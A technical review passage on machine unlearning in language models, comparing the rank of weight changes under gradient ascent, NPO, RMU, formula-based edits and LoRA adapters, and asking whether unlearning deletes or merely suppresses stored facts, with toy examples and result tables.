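Even the truncated steps are not low-rank by the standards of an adapter. The attention matrices in that model are 4,096 entries wide, so 20 per cent is 819 pieces, and five steps with different leading directions could together reach a rank of 4,095. Bai and colleagues also trained with AdamW, and if it rescales the truncated gradient entry by entry, the limit of 819 no longer holds even for one step. (They use the term "effective rank" for the number of singular values clearly above zero, which is not Roy and Vetterli's measure.)

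Their test of harsher limits comes from a small image classifier that had to forget a tenth of its training pictures. They scored each version by its average distance from a model retrained without those pictures, so lower is better:

| Share of pieces kept at each step | Distance from retrained model |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.86 |
| 30 per cent | 1.32 |
| 50 per cent | 1.23 |
| 70 per cent | 1.10 |
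| 90 per cent | 1.15 |

The method without truncation scored 1.21. Scores varied by about 0.2 between repeated runs, so only the 10 per cent row, which kept just the strongest tenth of each step, is clearly worse. The result for this network is a reason not to assume that the leading directions are enough on their own.

### Orientation is a separate question from rank

*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to remove mathematical reasoning that a model had gained through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Before any unlearning, 99.98 per cent of each training update, measured by sum of squares, lay outside the leading singular directions of the base model's weights. This figure, which is also easy to misread, was the same for the supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed.

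Those updates taught the model something, so the figure does not describe unlearning updates, although it appears in a paper about unlearning. It also measures which directions an update uses, not how many. An update of rank 1 or rank 1,000 can lie entirely outside the leading directions of W.

The paper also gives no baseline to show that the figure is surprising. Suppose W is 1,500 by 1,500 and "leading" means its top 21 input directions and top 21 output directions. The part of an update that connects the two groups has 21 × 21 = 441 dimensions out of 2.25 million, so a random update would have about 0.02 per cent of its sum of squares there and 99.98 per cent outside. With a larger leading group, the same figure would mean that training had avoided those directions. Zhou and colleagues don't state how many directions they counted as leading.

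### What to expect from each method

The losses imply that, without a retain term, the first step of gradient ascent or NPO has the same rank, by every measure, as the first step of ordinary fine-tuning on the forget set. NPO's braking factor starts at 1, so its first gradient equals that of gradient ascent. Both are the negative of the fine-tuning gradient, provided all three methods weight the texts in the same way, and changing a matrix's sign doesn't change its singular values.

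Any difference from ordinary fine-tuning has to develop later in training. Ordinary fine-tuning slows down as the model fits the text, but gradient ascent doesn't. If gradient ascent makes the model collapse into producing the same few tokens everywhere, the error signals for different texts will share a direction, which would concentrate the later steps along it. NPO's later steps depend mostly on the texts the model hasn't yet forgotten. That could limit each step to fewer directions, but those directions may change as the model forgets more texts.

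RMU offers the best case for low rank, though only in some matrices. Consider a matrix that writes directly into the output of the chosen layer. For a forget-set activation h(t), the derivative of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² is 2(h(t) − c·u), so the forget gradient for this matrix is, up to a constant,

Σ h(t)x(t)ᵀ − c · u(Σ x(t))ᵀ.

The term on the right has rank 1, no matter how many tokens the batch contains. If c is large compared with the activations, this term dominates early in training, so the gradient is close to rank 1. The retain loss doesn't affect the gradient at first, because its own gradient is zero until the activations move.

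Both advantages fade as the forget activations approach the target, because the remaining differences h(t) − c·u no longer share one direction and the retain gradient grows as activations on the retain set drift. In earlier layers, the training signal has also passed back through nonlinear functions that treat each word-piece differently. The set-up also affects the result. Choi and colleagues used c = 2 on TOFU and trained all the layers, not just three, so two models labelled "RMU" could have quite different weight deltas. The related method LUNAR makes a nearly rank-1 edit, so such a result is possible in practice, but RMU's single target direction does not guarantee it.

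The answer also depends on the measure:

- **Exact rank** is likely to be high for any of these methods under full fine-tuning with AdamW, unless the forget set is tiny. This reveals very little about forgetting.
- **Stable rank** is where the low-rank claim is most plausible, since one component shared by many word-pieces is enough to bring it down. RMU's output matrices are the strongest candidates.
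- **90 per cent rank and effective rank** are harder to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning reached hundreds or more, but with far more training, and the gradient studies don't translate into a value for the finished ΔW.

Measuring the rank of the updates directly would take little compute. An experimenter could start from one TOFU model and run gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, each with and without a retain term, keeping the weights in 32-bit precision. The smaller Llama model has about a hundred large matrices, and an ordinary computer can find the singular values of the change in each. The experimenter would report all four measures for every matrix at several points in each run, alongside the same measures for noise of the same shape.

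Two further runs would separate the possible causes. The matched fine-tuning run described earlier would control for data and run length, and repeating the unlearning with plain gradient descent would show how much AdamW contributes to the low rank. If NPO's weight delta had a 90 per cent rank of 40 and the matched fine-tuning run's had one of 400, NPO would be unusually low-rank by that measure. If both had a rank of 40, the short run and narrow set of texts would be a better explanation than the unlearning loss.

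## What a low-rank update can and cannot remove

A LoRA adapter's rank limit weakens unlearning only if thorough forgetting requires a higher-rank update than the adapter allows. The required rank depends on whether the update deletes the stored facts or masks them with a stronger signal. A memory small enough to write out in full shows the difference.

### A toy memory

Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be the standard basis vectors in four dimensions, so e₁ is (1, 0, 0, 0) and e₂ is (0, 1, 0, 0). A 4 by 4 matrix W maps e₁, e₂ and e₃ to themselves and e₄ to zero. Each input represents a question, and the output is its answer. The task is to forget the answers to e₁ and e₂ and keep the answer to e₃.

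One option is to add a large, meaningless vector, 10·e₄, to both unwanted answers. The weight delta is 10·e₄(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ, which has rank 1. Another option is to subtract the answers themselves. The weight delta is then −e₁e₁ᵀ − e₂e₂ᵀ, which has rank 2. The resulting memories are

```
suppression              deletion
[  1   0   0   0 ]       [ 0  0  0  0 ]
[  0   1   0   0 ]       [ 0  0  0  0 ]
[  0   0   1   0 ]       [ 0  0  1  0 ]
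[ 10  10   0   0 ]       [ 0  0  0  0 ]
```

where column i is the answer to eᵢ.

After suppression, the answers to e₁ and e₂ are (1, 0, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 0, 10). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, so anything that takes them as input gets nearly the same vector for both questions. But projecting out e₄, which here means setting the last entry to zero, recovers both original answers exactly. After deletion, both answers are zero, so the originals can't be recovered from them.

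A rank-1 change cannot delete both facts, because it maps at least one nonzero combination of e₁ and e₂ to zero, and the memory still gives its old answer for that combination. In the suppressed memory, the combination is e₁ − e₂, which still returns e₁ − e₂. With n independent facts, one extra direction is still enough to suppress all the answers, but deleting them takes rank n, because an update of rank r leaves the outputs unchanged for at least n − r independent combinations of the forget inputs.

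Forgetting only which answer belongs to which question takes a slightly lower rank than erasing the answers entirely. The rank-1 change −½(e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ makes both questions return (½, ½, 0, 0). This output still shows which two answers were stored, but not which question each belonged to. For n facts, the change needs rank n − 1, compared with rank n for erasing the answers.

Exact deletion by subtraction works in a trained system with this kind of structure. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a sequence model that turns each fact into a key-value pair and adds the pairs together in one memory vector. To erase a fact, the experimenter recomputes its pair from the text and subtracts it. With five facts in memory, recall of the erased fact fell from 82.5 to 4.3 per cent, close to the 3.8 per cent expected from guessing, while recall of the other four was 84.1 per cent. Reading the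 memory vector alone also gave chance accuracy. The method requires knowing exactly what each fact added to the memory, and gradient descent leaves no such record in a language model's weights.

### Where language models depart from the toy

The toy memory gives every fact its own direction, but facts in a language model overlap. If the inputs for forty questions about two authors span only five directions at some matrix, a rank-5 update can delete that matrix's outputs for all forty.

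Removing a fact is harder when its question overlaps with one to keep. Suppose the question to keep is e₁ + e₃ instead of e₃. Subtracting e₁e₁ᵀ would damage its answer. The change −e₁(e₁ − e₃)ᵀ avoids this because it sends e₁ to −e₁ and e₁ + e₃ to zero, and it still has rank 1. If the question to keep is e₁ + 0.1·e₃, which is much closer to e₁, the change has to be −e₁(e₁ − 10·e₃)ᵀ. This change is seven times larger and adds 10·e₁ to the answer for any input that contains e₃. Protecting a nearby fact therefore increases the update's size and side effects, but not its rank. Sometimes no linear edit works. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies small networks that can store two attributes in opposite directions along one axis, where an edit that removes one attribute's direction also removes the other's.

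A LoRA adapter also has rank r in each matrix it changes, so its total number of directions grows with the number of matrices. If two toy memories are connected so that the second receives the first one's output, a rank-1 change in each can delete e₁ from the first and e₂ from the second, removing both facts. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers, a rank-8 adapter on seven matrices per layer covers 224 matrices and has 224 × 8 = 1,792 directions. These aren't interchangeable, since a change in layer 3 can't always remove what layer 20 adds, but a forget set of a few hundred facts isn't obviously too large for such an adapter. When *LUNE* (2025) tested different ranks, most of the improvement came between ranks 2 and 16.

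Copies of a fact in other layers are a bigger obstacle. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running sum, so two layers can supply the same fact, and deleting it from one leaves the copy in the other. If training changes only one of them, it can make that layer store the negative of the answer, so that the two contributions sum to zero. The output then shows no trace of the fact, although both layers still contain it. *MAAT* (2026) reports that facts of every question type it examined were spread evenly across a model's layers.

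A fact can also survive because the model can infer it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds these supporting facts and unlearns them too. With LoRA, this raised gradient ascent's score for unlearning effectiveness from 0.109 to 0.789, but did some damage to related knowledge and reasoning. The adapter was evidently capable of much more forgetting than training on the ordinary forget set had produced.

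High rank doesn't guarantee deletion either. The updates −c(e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ) all have rank 2 by all four measures, so rank can't be used to distinguish the one that deletes the answers, c = 1, from the others. At c = 0.999, the answers remain at a thousandth of their size, and multiplying by 1,000 restores them. At c = 2, their signs are flipped.

### Edits whose rank follows from the forget set

Some unlearning methods calculate the weight change from a formula instead of training, which makes its maximum rank easy to work out. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, run forget and retain texts through the model once and record the inputs to a chosen matrix. The forget inputs are the columns of X_f. For each one they choose a shift d that they want to see in the output, and these shifts are the columns of D. They then look for the weight change P that minimises

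w_r · average of ‖Px‖² over retain inputs
+ w_f · average of ‖Px − d‖² over forget inputs
+ μ‖P‖²,

where w_r, w_f and μ are positive weights. With s forget inputs, the unique solution is

P = (w_f/s) · D · X_fᵀ · A⁻¹.

The matrix A is built from the forget and retain inputs. Multiplying by its inverse turns the edit away from directions that the retain text uses, much as e₁ became e₁ − e₃ in the toy memory. Because A is invertible, this multiplication doesn't change the rank, so the rank of P can't exceed the rank of D or of X_f.

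To remove hazardous biology knowledge, Batorski and colleagues use the same shift c·u for every forget token, where u is a random unit vector. All the columns of D are then equal, so the weight change P has rank 1. Applying it to one matrix of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 73 to 29 per cent, close to chance, and general-knowledge accuracy from 65 to 55 per cent.

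A rank-1 change can therefore make a real model fail the quiz, but it has the same form as the suppression in the toy memory. The formula sets the layer's target output to its old answer plus c·u, so the old answer may still be present. Projecting u out of the activations would test this directly.

When the benchmark measures generated text, GROM uses a different target. For each forget token, it subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction that most increases that token's score, with less weight on tokens that are also common in the retain text. The rank of D is then at most the number of different tokens it suppresses, which can be in the hundreds or more. Removing one forget example from the calculation changes P by a matrix whose rank is at most the number of tokens in that example's answer.

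Batorski and colleagues say that this edit removes content from the weights instead of masking it, and their main evidence is the 4-bit rounding test. On a benchmark for forgetting Harry Potter novels, rounding raised verbatim recall from 2.4 to 2.9 for GROM and from 0 to 72.5 for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. GROM's resistance to rounding is useful in practice, but it doesn't prove that the content is gone. The toy memory after suppression contains only the numbers 0, 1 and 10, so rounding it to whole numbers changes nothing, and its answers are still readable.

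The size of GROM's shift is another reason for doubt. It depends on the token but not on how strongly the layer was promoting that token, so it will usually overshoot or undershoot exact removal. On the TOFU split with twenty authors to forget, a model that had never seen those authors gave the reference answers an average probability of 0.12, while GROM's model gave them almost none. This looks more like suppressing the answers than never having learned them. On the Harry Potter benchmark, however, a test for traces of training on the forget texts gave nearly the same result for GROM's model as for a retrained model.

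*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the toy memory's deletion. It takes the outputs that a layer produces for n forget facts, finds perpendicular unit vectors V that span those outputs, and multiplies the layer's matrix W by a new matrix that contains the projection I − VVᵀ. In the toy memory, V consists of e₁ and e₂, and the projection alone gives exactly the deletion matrix. The full formula also redirects the forget inputs towards a neutral target, such as the end-of-text signal. The weight delta is therefore the sum of a removal part, −VVᵀW, with rank at most n, and a redirection part, with rank at most the number of distinct targets. With one shared target, the total rank is at most n + 1.

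The projection removes these output directions for every input, including inputs about facts the model should keep. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose layers output 3,072 numbers, fifty facts take up less than 2 per cent of the available directions, but a thousand could take up a third. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend the formula only for small forget sets and use gradient descent to learn an additive change for larger ones.

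Removing the directions didn't reliably remove the knowledge. Lin and colleagues report that ZeroUnlearn reduced the average probability of the original answers to zero on one collection of facts. When Batorski and colleagues reran it on the 3-billion-parameter model with fifty facts from another collection, ZsRE, the figure fell only from 32.8 to 27.9 per cent. GROM, which pushes answers away instead of deleting directions, lowered it to 3.5 per cent. Lin and colleagues' own gradient variant, with a thousand ZsRE facts, lowered it from 33.8 to 25.3 per cent. Copies of the facts in layers that ZeroUnlearn didn't edit would explain why so much knowledge remained, although neither paper isolates the cause.

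*AI Engram* (2026) gives another subtraction formula, which assigns each concept a share of W based on how much its activations contribute along each input direction, then subtracts the unwanted concepts' shares. In the toy memory, this deletes those concepts exactly. But if a forget concept and a retain concept use a direction equally, the formula halves W's effect along that direction, leaving the answer to be forgotten weaker but still readable.

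### The first step of a LoRA adapter

An adapter could in principle learn any weight change of rank r, but its random starting values restrict its first updates. Shuttleworth and colleagues derive this by comparing one step of plain gradient descent on the full matrix with one step on an adapter.

Write H for the gradient that full fine-tuning would use, so that its first update is −η·H, and set α = r to keep the scaling constant out of the formulas. The gradient is H·Aᵀ for B and Bᵀ·H for A. B starts at zero, so A's gradient is zero and A doesn't move. B becomes −η·H·Aᵀ, and the first weight change is

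ΔW = BA = −η · H · AᵀA.

(For other values of α, a factor of (α/r)² appears in front.)

The only difference from full fine-tuning is the factor AᵀA. If the r rows of A are perpendicular and have length one, this factor is exactly the projection onto the r-dimensional space they span. Random rows in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so the factor is close to a rescaled projection. After its first step, the adapter can respond only to the part of each input that lies in this space. For a random space of 8 dimensions among 4,096, that part holds on average 0.2 per cent of an input's squared length. Adam changes the values in B but doesn't remove this limit, because every row of BA is still a linear combination of the rows of A.

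The limit can affect deletion and suppression differently. Suppose the toy memory has a rank-1 adapter whose A is the single row (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, the direction that the two forget questions share. If full fine-tuning's first step were the suppression update, multiplying it by AᵀA would leave it unchanged, because that update uses only the shared direction. If the first step were the deletion update, the same multiplication would turn it into −½(e₁ + e₂)(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ. The memory would then answer e₁ with ½(e₁ − e₂) and e₂ with −½(e₁ − e₂), so the difference between the two answers would not change.

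From the second step onwards, B is no longer zero, so the rows of A start to turn towards the inputs. Long training can therefore make up for a poor starting space. But unlearning runs are often short, and longer runs tend to damage the rest of the model, so the starting space may matter more in unlearning than in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Choosing the starting directions

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, an early study of LoRA unlearning, tried to make GPT-Neo models forget 32 memorised passages. They used gradient ascent on those passages and normal training on the retain set. With ordinary LoRA adapters, the models often failed to forget enough within 20 epochs. More epochs or larger steps made them forget enough but badly damaged their other abilities.

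Their method, LoKU, changes both the loss and the starting point. The new loss, for a token with probability p(true), is

1 + p(true) − p(best other),

where the last term is the probability of the most likely alternative. Unlike the gradient ascent loss it has a lower bound, and it mostly moves probability from the unwanted token to one plausible replacement. For the starting point, they estimate how sensitive the forget and retain losses are to each weight and take the ratio. They then scale each row of W by the importance of its weights and use SVD to find the r pieces that matter most for the forget set. These pieces become the adapter's starting values. To keep the model's behaviour the same at first, they subtract the pieces from the frozen weights.

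B now starts with nonzero values, so the first step is approximately −η(H·AᵀA + BBᵀ·H). The added term, BBᵀ·H, can respond to any input, but its outputs lie in the span of B's columns. The final weight delta is the trained adapter minus the starting one, so its rank can reach 2r. Unlike in ordinary LoRA, removing the adapter does not restore the original model, because the frozen weights have changed too.

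For the 2.7-billion-parameter model and adapters of rank 16, Cha and colleagues trained until the passages were no easier to extract than text the model had never seen. They then measured perplexity on general text, where lower is better:

| Loss and type of training | Passes needed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | none | 10.4 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain term, all weights | 8.0 | 17.9 |
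| Gradient ascent plus retain term, ordinary LoRA | 14.0 | 61.1 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain term, LoRA with chosen start | 6.8 | 68.7 |
| New loss, all weights | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| New loss, ordinary LoRA | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| New loss, LoRA with chosen start (LoKU) | 10.3 | 16.0 |

The chosen initialization sped up forgetting with both losses, but improved the finished model only with the new loss. LoKU did much better than ordinary LoRA, but full fine-tuning with the same loss still did less damage. Results also depended on which matrices had adapters. In the smallest model, adapters on only the attention layers' query and value matrices failed to meet the forgetting standard, while adapters on the feed-forward layers met it far more often.

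Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, object to scoring individual weights, because one weight usually helps to represent many concepts. Their method, ReGLU, compares activations instead. From a sample of each set, they compute how strongly a layer's outputs extend in every direction, as the matrices Cov_F for forget text and Cov_R for retain text. They start the adapter in the r leading directions of

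(1 − β)·Cov_F − β·Cov_R.

Suppose the outputs have an average squared size of 9 on forget text and 15 on retain text along one direction, and of 4 and 0.5 along another. With β = 0.3, ReGLU scores the first direction 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 15 = 1.8 and the second 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.65. The second ranks higher, even though its outputs are smaller on forget text, because they are much smaller on retain text. With β = 0.1, the first ranks higher. In the ReGLU experiments, β = 0.3 worked best.

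ReGLU also penalizes the adapter during training for writing along the main output directions of the retain set. VILA refines LoKU's starting point. The table gives average accuracy on the biology and computer security questions of WMDP for Zephyr, which scored 54.6 per cent before unlearning. Every version had to keep at least 95 per cent of the model's general knowledge score.

| Adapter | Gradient ascent plus retain term | LoKU's loss |
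|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 47.7 | 47.2 |
| LoKU's starting point | 50.2 | 48.8 |
| VILA | 38.1 | 51.0 |
| ReGLU | 35.1 | 41.4 |

LoKU's starting point, which had helped with memorised passages, did slightly worse than a random one here. ReGLU's starting point and penalty each contributed: with the gradient ascent loss, the starting point alone brought the average to 39.9 and the penalty alone brought it to 40.4. On TOFU, ReGLU usually came closest to a retrained model, though LoKU's starting point beat it in two of the twelve comparisons. ReGLU's best biology score, 41.8 per cent, is well above the 31.2 that RMU reached on the same model by training three layers, although the papers' set-ups differ.

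If the forgotten answers lie along output directions that retained facts also use, ReGLU's penalty may discourage the adapter from subtracting them. It does not penalize writing a large vector in an unused direction, as the toy memory's suppression does. Better scores on both sets could therefore come with less deletion, which only a recovery test would detect. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses retain-set activations to restrict a separate adapter placed after the feed-forward layers. It does not try to delete anything from the stored weights, and removing the adapter restores the original computation.

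### Intruder dimensions

LoRA also tends to create intruder dimensions in the weights, which full fine-tuning mostly doesn't. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the SVD of each weight matrix before and after training. They define an intruder dimension as a singular vector of the new matrix whose cosine similarity to every singular vector of the old matrix is below a chosen threshold. The harmful intruder dimensions have large singular values.

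For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 4, 3, 2 and 1 has the four coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Adding 10·vvᵀ, where v = (½, ½, ½, ½), gives a matrix with a leading singular value of 12.6. The corresponding singular vector has a cosine similarity of at most 0.58 with any of the original ones. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the original singular vectors would have a similarity of only 0.016 with each.

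In Llama models fine-tuned on code or mathematics, LoRA produced intruders among the ten leading singular vectors at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics. *VeFA* (2025) criticises the cosine test because reordering singular vectors can lower the similarity between corresponding ones without any loss of knowledge. Shuttleworth and colleagues compare each new vector with all the old ones, so reordering alone wouldn't mislead them, but they would still count a blend of several old directions as new.

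One test of whether intruders do harm was to multiply the top intruder's singular value in each matrix by a factor between 0 and 1. In a Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 256, a factor of 0.3 undid a third of the damage to its predictions on general text and lowered its mathematics accuracy by only 0.1 per cent. At rank 16, the same factor undid 46.5 per cent of the damage but lowered accuracy by 15 per cent, so the intruders also contributed to the new skill. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar size made the damage worse, which suggests that the benefit was specific to the intruders.

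Concentration explains much of the difference between the training methods. An update of norm 10 has a single singular value of 10 if it has rank one, but a thousand singular values of about 0.32 if it is spread evenly over a thousand directions. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculate how large an update's largest singular value must be before an intruder appears, using only the singular values of the original matrix. Full fine-tuning stayed far below this threshold. LoRA at rank 256 crossed it in 91 per cent of the adapted matrices in a Mistral model, 8 to 17 per cent of those in Qwen and Llama models, and none of those in OLMo-2. Among updates of equal norm, matrices above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much damage as those below it.

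All of this concerns accidental forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while it learns something new. In deliberate unlearning, such a loss counts as damage to the retain set. Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA "forgets less" means that it did less of this damage, not that LoRA is worse at unlearning. Steele found that adapter ranks from 1 to 32 gave nearly the same accidental forgetting when successive tasks used almost perpendicular directions, but this doesn't show what rank is needed to delete a fact.

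Intruders could still matter for deliberate unlearning, because a large new output direction also masks the answers in the toy memory. If an unlearned model contains such an intruder, shrinking it might restore performance on the retain set, bring back the forgotten knowledge, or both. Repeating the scaling experiment on models unlearned with LoRA, and scoring the forget and retain sets separately, could show which happens.

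Repeated unlearning is a more immediate concern. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small model on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each one. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full fine-tuning, especially at the lowest ranks. A developer who merges a new low-rank adapter for each deletion request risks the same cumulative damage to what the model was supposed to keep.

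## LoRA and full fine-tuning compared: forgetting and recovery

A LoRA adapter can make only low-rank changes, and its random initialization restricts the first changes it makes. Experiments that compare LoRA with full fine-tuning can show whether these limits weaken forgetting in practice. Most of these experiments test the model right after unlearning, and only a few then test whether the lost answers can be recovered.

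### Forgetting at different ranks

*LUNE* reports results for adapter ranks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The method trains the adapter on false answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", using ordinary next-word prediction and no retain set. The four datasets covered invented personal relationships, real-world facts, private information and TOFU's fictional authors. The experiments used a Llama 2 model for the private information and Mistral for the rest, both with about 7 billion parameters.

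The unlearning success rate is the share of forget prompts on which the model no longer gives the original answer. Utility retention is the model's performance on unrelated material as a share of its performance before unlearning. On every dataset, both scores generally rose with rank up to 16 and then levelled off. Ranks 2 and 4 did noticeably worse.

The rank limit applied separately to each of the 192 adapted matrices in Mistral, so this doesn't mean that forgetting needs 16 directions. The model also had to learn the replacement answers, and a low rank may have limited that learning more than the forgetting.

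*Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar curve for Mistral on four benchmarks, including WMDP. The success rate rose on all four as the rank increased from 2 to 16. Ranks of 8 to 12 gave most of the gain and kept utility within about 1.5 points of the original model's.

The rank in this experiment is the rank of the adapter, not of the weight change, so this isn't a second measurement of the same thing. The method attaches an adapter only to read its gradients. It averages them over five paraphrases of the question and passes the result to a separate network, the decoder, which predicts the gradient for the full weights. The experimenters train the decoder on a smaller model, using 1,000 examples for which they compute both the adapter and full gradients. The method then updates the large model with one step along the predicted full gradient, so the weight change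 can have any rank.

The rank still matters because the adapter's first gradient is H·Aᵀ, as derived earlier, where H is the full gradient. Each row of A supplies one combination of H's columns, so raising the rank from 2 to 16 gives the decoder 16 combinations instead of 2. The sweep therefore measures how much of the full gradient the decoder needs.

### Forgetting scores side by side

*LUNE* also compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in two ways, with opposite results. The first comparison is between the paper's own adapter method and full fine-tuning. The second uses an older method that also trains on negative examples, applied once to all weights and once through adapters. The table gives the unlearning success rates in per cent.

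| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LUNE's adapter | Older method, all weights | Older method, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented relationships | 88.7 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 89.3 |
| Real-world facts | 85.1 | 88.5 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| Private information | 89.0 | 91.8 | 88.9 | 87.4 |
| TOFU | 86.4 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 84.2 |

LoRA does better than full fine-tuning in every row of the first comparison and worse in every row of the second. It also kept 4 to 5 points more utility in the first and about 1 point less in the second.

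The two LoRA columns differ by 2 to 5 points, which is at least as large as most of the gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The paper attributes LUNE's lead over the other adapter to its choice of matrices, its rank search, early stopping and more varied negative examples. The second comparison kept all other settings identical, which probably put LoRA at a disadvantage because adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Neither comparison isolates the effect of rank.

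In an earlier study, *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained rank-8 adapters at four learning rates and reported the one that best balanced forgetting and utility. They unlearned TOFU authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and facts about twenty real people from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

Their forgetting and utility scores both run from 0 to 1. The forgetting score combines several measures, including word overlap with the original answer, similarity of meaning and the probability of the answer. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tested their own maximum entropy loss, which pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability. Every run in the table also trained normally on a retain set.

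| Task and forget loss | Forgetting, all weights | Forgetting, LoRA | Utility, all weights | Utility, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten authors, gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Ten authors, NPO | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Ten authors, maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Twenty authors, gradient ascent | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Twenty real people, gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
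| Twenty real people, maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that LoRA better preserves utility and sometimes forgets slightly less. The top row is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the fully fine-tuned model had collapsed, while the LoRA model had barely changed and had forgotten only half as much.

The rows with equal forgetting are more informative. With maximum entropy on ten authors, LoRA and full fine-tuning have equal scores on both measures. With gradient ascent on real people, LoRA keeps much more utility, and its accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems is 70 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for full fine-tuning. But when the retain term penalises drift from the original predictions, LoRA does worse on the same problems after gradient ascent, scoring 1 per cent against 24 per cent for full fine-tuning.

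A rank-8 adapter can match full fine-tuning when the only test is the model's output immediately after unlearning. The choice of loss function made more difference than the choice between the adapter and full fine-tuning.

### Why gradient ascent goes wrong in an adapter

In the experiments on memorised passages described earlier, gradient ascent with a retain term did far more damage through LoRA than through full fine-tuning. In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) call combining ascent with a retain term the gradient difference method, and suggest why it becomes unstable.

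Take a vocabulary of two words, and let p be the probability of the correct one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's two raw output scores is

(p − 1, 1 − p).

Ordinary training stabilizes because the gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, but gradient ascent moves p towards 0, where the gradient approaches (−1, 1) and so never vanishes.

For a simple feed-forward network, Garg and colleagues prove that if gradient ascent drives the loss to infinity, the raw output scores go to infinity too. Either the final layer's weights must then grow without limit, or its inputs must, which makes its gradients grow without limit as well. Under further assumptions, the growth spreads to earlier layers. In an experiment, they used the gradient difference method to train rank-4 adapters on Phi-1.5B, a small language model, to forget twenty TOFU authors. The gradient norm in the feed-forward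 layers reached about 100,000 within 1,000 steps, while it was much smaller in the attention layers.

The theorems apply to gradient ascent with or without an adapter, so they don't explain why LoRA would suffer more. The product form of the adapter suggests a reason. Shrink the matrix to a single weight and suppose that the forget loss pushes it with a constant force g. Under full fine-tuning the weight change after time t is

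g·t.

In an adapter, the change is b·a. The push on b is g·a and the push on a is g·b, so each factor speeds up the other's growth. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the change is

½ · sinh(2·g·t),

which grows exponentially. When g·t is 3, full fine-tuning has moved the weight by 3 and the adapter has moved it by about 101. Adam limits the size of each step, so under Adam the product would grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. That is still faster than a single weight, whose growth under a steady push is proportional to the number of steps.

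*Stable Forgetting* remedies this by passing every entry of the feed-forward adapters' product through a bounded function, either tanh or a sine wave. The table shows the results of unlearning twenty authors from Phi-1.5B. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on those authors. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between them, and a value below 0.05 conventionally means it does. The last two columns give word overlap with the reference answers.

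| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Never trained on the authors | 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Gradient difference, all weights | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference, LoRA | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference, tanh adapter | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
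| Gradient difference, sine adapter | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Maximum entropy, LoRA | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

After the ordinary LoRA run, the model still answered most of the forget questions, and its overlap on the retain set had fallen by half.

The sine adapter fixed this, but it both bounds the entries and raises the rank. Taking the sine of every entry of a rank-4 matrix generally gives a high-rank matrix. We therefore can't tell from this result alone whether stability or extra rank fixed the problem.

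The bottom row uses the maximum-entropy loss, which is bounded because a model can't be more than completely uncertain. With this loss, an ordinary rank-4 adapter came close to the sine adapter on forget quality and equalled it on utility. Rank 4 was therefore enough to pass this test, and the failure of the ordinary LoRA run seems to come from the unbounded loss rather than the low rank.

Forget quality is an unreliable measure, though. Yuan and colleagues measured it during a maximum entropy run on the larger Llama 2 model, also with twenty authors. It was 2 × 10⁻¹³ after the first pass through the data, 0.29 after the second and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ after the third, so a high value can depend on stopping at the right moment. When forget quality peaked, the model answered a question about an author's parents with random word fragments, which a model never trained on that author would not do. The evidence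 that the sine method scales up is also unclear, because *Stable Forgetting* reports forget qualities of 0.85 to 0.92 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in its text but 0.42 to 0.48 in its table.

### Relearning after each kind of unlearning

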